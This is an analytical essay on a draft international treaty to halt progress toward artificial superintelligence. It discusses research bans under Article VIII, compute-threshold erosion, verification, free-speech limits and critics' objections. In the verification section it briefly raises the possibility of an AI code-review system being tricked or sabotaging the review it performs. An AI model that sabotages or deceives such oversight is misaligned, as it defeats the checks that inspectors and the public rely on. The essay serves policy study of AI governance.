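China's draft list would control which AI methods leave the country, but Chinese laboratories could still develop any method. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty that would ban some of the research itself. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Nate Soares. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet and offer their draft as a long-term goal.

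The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. For legal purposes, the draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The authors think developers are not on track to make such a system safe before they build it. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using the AI they already have.

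### Why limits on chips would not be enough

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the American and Chinese export rules, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals.

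Scher and colleagues argue that better algorithms would erode these limits. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need:

10^24 / 3^t FLOP

Sixteen H100s would take about two years to do 10^24 FLOP. After four years of progress at this rate, they could train an equally capable model in nine days, and after five years, in three days. The three-day run would take only 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so nobody would have to report it.

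A single method that halves the computation needed for training is equivalent to about seven and a half months of progress at the usual rate. By one estimate, the transformer cut that computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The treaty's drafters consider such jumps especially dangerous because inspectors might get little warning. A different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips.

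The coalition could lower its thresholds every year instead of restricting research, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. The authors doubt this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable. They therefore argue for restricting research partly because watching thousands of researchers is less intrusive than watching everyone's computer.

The threefold rate may be too high under the treaty, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, and the treaty would keep everyone's training runs fairly small. If the computation needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the erosion that takes five years at the threefold rate would take more than thirteen. That would weaken the case for restricting research immediately, but erosion would still be a problem for a halt lasting several decades.

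### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance with this Agreement" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It gives four examples:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training a model across many scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds
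- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

The last two are on the list partly because inspectors find data centres by their size and electricity use, and better chips would make a data centre easier to hide.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

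An international office, the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, would classify all restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, supervise, teach or publish it. The treaty would forbid many kinds of assistance so that nobody could evade the ban by dividing a project among countries, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

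The division could also redraw these boundaries, on its own initiative or when a researcher asked. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

Unlike the American export rules, Article VIII has no exemption for published information, and it would require governments to prevent the publication of prohibited results. Read literally, the article could bar a professor from teaching a method that is already in textbooks. The division would presumably avoid this, since the draft also provides for a whitelist of techniques allowed in monitored training runs, and established methods such as Muon would be natural candidates for it.

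### Four papers under the draft

Suppose a hospital team writes a paper about a model that finds tumours on chest scans. The draft permits the paper because it lists medical diagnosis among the applications it encourages. The technical body could also exempt a very large medical model from the training limits. The draft might restrict the paper only if the team had invented a new type of neural network that also improved general-purpose models. The team could then publish its results on tumours, but might have to leave out the network's design.

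An engineer who designs an AI chip that does the same work with 5% less electricity would clearly be doing restricted research, because the draft covers any "more efficient" AI chip, however small the improvement. The division would only have to decide whether the work was controlled or prohibited. What counts as an AI chip is less certain, because the draft leaves the details to an annex. A chip that helps a hearing aid pick out speech could be both a restricted chip design and an encouraged application.

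The draft treaty is meant to stop research like the training method that halves costs, but under Article VIII an official would have to decide whether halving counts as a "dramatic" reduction. The treaty's commentary is stricter than the article and calls for a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A method that saves 3% would be restricted under the commentary but probably not under the article. Yet 23 successive savings of 3% also halve the cost, which is the "slow drip" problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

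An interpretability study is the hardest of the four to classify. The draft doesn't list it among the examples of restricted research, but has no general exemption for safety research either. The division would have to predict whether the study would materially advance AI. Olsson's paper on induction heads would probably have passed, because officials could hardly have foreseen that it would help Fu and Dao design a new kind of model. The division would have had more reason to restrict Fu and Dao's own paper.

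The draft therefore requires officials to judge research by its content and to forecast what a result will lead to. This test is easiest to apply to chip designs and medical applications and hardest for general algorithms, which are the main reason for having it.

### How inspectors might check

In June 2026 Scher, the draft's first-named author, listed 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify such restrictions. He noted that five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense. Others include protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable.

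Prepublication review would require laboratories doing controlled research to submit their results before publishing them. AI classifiers could speed up the checks. Computer scientists in high-risk fields would have to stop developing their code in public, as many now do, because otherwise the method would be public before the review began.

The laboratories would also register their research plans in advance. This would help honest researchers avoid breaking the rules by accident, and anyone who skipped it would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding. Scher concedes that it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to.

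Under a third mechanism, an AI system would read all the code at a high-risk laboratory and report only suspected violations, so inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's other secrets. The inspectors would need to be sure that the system had read the right code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the review.

The most promising way to detect a cheaper training method may be to review the code for runs on monitored chips. A secret team could discover the method on a few chips, but it would save little money until someone used it in a large run, whose code inspectors could check for unfamiliar methods. They couldn't inspect a data centre they didn't know about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

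His estimates of how many people inspectors would have to watch are informal. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for researchers relevant to the most advanced systems. He expects a ban to reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

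If progress were proportional to effort, the threefold gain that now takes a year would take ten years at the upper figure and a century at the lower one. It probably isn't. Many groups now duplicate one another's work, and a smaller number could concentrate on the best ideas. But people working in secret would have fewer chips and fewer colleagues to find their mistakes.

Scher deliberately doesn't specify which research governments should restrict. This matters little for setting up a whistleblower phone line, but reviewers of papers, plans and code need a definition before they can start. An AI reviewer might recognise that a training algorithm is new, but whether Article VIII bans it depends on how far it would advance AI, and nobody has yet written instructions for judging that.

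### Free speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an American law classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". To defend it in court, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren thought *The Progressive*'s article met that standard in 1979, when the government could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused comparable destruction, and that they knew of no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

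This is a significant concession, because Scher helped write the treaty and both authors consider classification a sound policy. They also expect courts to protect training algorithms more readily than weights, since engineers write algorithms for one another to read and discuss. A research ban would therefore cover the material that is hardest to restrict under American law.

The paper proposes that Congress pass a new law, using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. The law would include provisions justifying the restraint and exempt the responsible agency from ordinary rule-making, in which reviews and public comment can take more than half a year. A faster agency could keep up with the science, but researchers would have less warning of what was about to become illegal. Signing a treaty wouldn't avoid the constitutional problem, because American treaties can't override the First Amendment.

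### The case for leaving research free

Many people object to research controls for reasons unrelated to the First Amendment. Open publication lets other scientists find errors, as Wen and colleagues did with exaggerated claims for new optimizers. A cheaper training method also helps universities and small companies that can't afford to compete now. The treaty would allow a better cancer detector, but medicine would miss whatever it might have gained from better general-purpose AI.

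The treaty could also hinder safety research. A new training method that researchers want to test for making models more honest might also make them more capable. Researchers could still study existing models, but the draft would cap any further training of them at 10^23 FLOP. Some researchers also hope that somewhat more advanced AI will help solve the safety problem, and the treaty would prevent them from building it.

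Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope their restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it. They caution against relying on AI to help with safety research, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may themselves be unsafe. They think a halt would give safety researchers time they don't have now.

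Critics also worry about the power the treaty would give governments. Officials would keep track of where certain researchers worked, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher acknowledges that bad actors could use such measures for political repression, and that well-meaning officials could harm research they never intended to restrict. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

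The strength of this argument depends largely on how likely disaster is. The authors argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. That figure is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower probability. Someone who thinks the danger is one in a thousand, or that superintelligence is many decades away, could reasonably decide that the harm the treaty would certainly do outweighs its benefits. The treaty also carries risks, including war.

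### Small experiments and AI researchers

Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s. The treaty would allow anyone to own 16 without monitoring. Scher accepts that inspectors could not reliably find all such clusters. He relies mainly on the law to deter most people, on whistleblowers to expose some of the rest, and on the need for larger experiments to make serious projects visible. This argument is convincing for companies, which can't easily hide hundreds of employees or sell a product based on a crime, but less so for a state programme or a few determined researchers with an idea that works on a small scale.

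The rules would also become harder to enforce if AI systems did the research. The 2025 draft said it wasn't obvious that the AI systems of that August could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Seven months after the draft was published, Scher expected AI systems to be doing much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A government can interview human researchers or watch where they work, but anyone with an AI researcher's weights and enough chips can make another copy of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that halting AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some research restrictions, but warns that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems did the research.

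The authors mainly reply that governments should act before such systems exist or spread. After that, governments would have to monitor what people ask AI systems to do and restrict access to the weights of models that can do AI research. Scher points out that closely monitoring machines raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people. But this would work only if almost every relevant group of chips were supervised.

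### Countries that stay outside

The treaty would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a country that was trying to build superintelligence. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

These measures work better against large data centres than against papers. If a researcher in a country outside the treaty posted a cheaper training method online, people in member countries could read it within minutes, and bombing a data centre wouldn't erase it. Members could still ban the method from monitored training runs, which would limit the damage at home but not in places without inspectors.

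Joining wouldn't remove all suspicion either. *The Closing Window* notes that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, as they may with military data centres. A country with no secret AI programme would then struggle to prove that it had none. The treaty's drafters know that the threat of force could escalate a dispute, but think that countries would be more careful if they knew in advance what might provoke a strike. Their reasoning assumes that leaders agree on how dangerous the research is. A nuclear-armed country that didn't agree might see the strike simply as an attack.

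### Milder proposals

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a treaty. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. One withheld paper contained measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The secrecy may have slowed the German bomb project considerably, but Szilard's group was small, had a common enemy and had little commercial interest in the result.

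In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, and the guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. American cryptographers later sent papers to the NSA for voluntary review. AI laboratories could similarly agree to show certain results to an outside panel before publication. This would avoid most of the constitutional problem, but a company that expected to profit from publishing could leave the agreement at any time.

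Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their treaty, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and a hotline. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering the systems' purposes, capabilities and hardware, but not their weights or algorithms. They would also notify each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate limits on research only after taking these steps.

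A domestic version could borrow from computer security. Developers and independent researchers who discovered a dangerous capability would report it confidentially to a government office, which would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare for it. If a model was good at hacking power stations, for example, the stations' operators could use it to find and repair flaws in their systems before the public got access to the model. The research would remain legal, and its authors could publish it later.

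A confidential report of a cheaper training method wouldn't give defenders anything to repair, but it could help officials decide how far to lower a computation threshold. A company could report that it had halved its costs without revealing how. Officials would first have to persuade companies that they wouldn't be punished for reporting honestly. Amazon's findings led to the June order on Anthropic's models, which may make companies hesitate to report their own discoveries.
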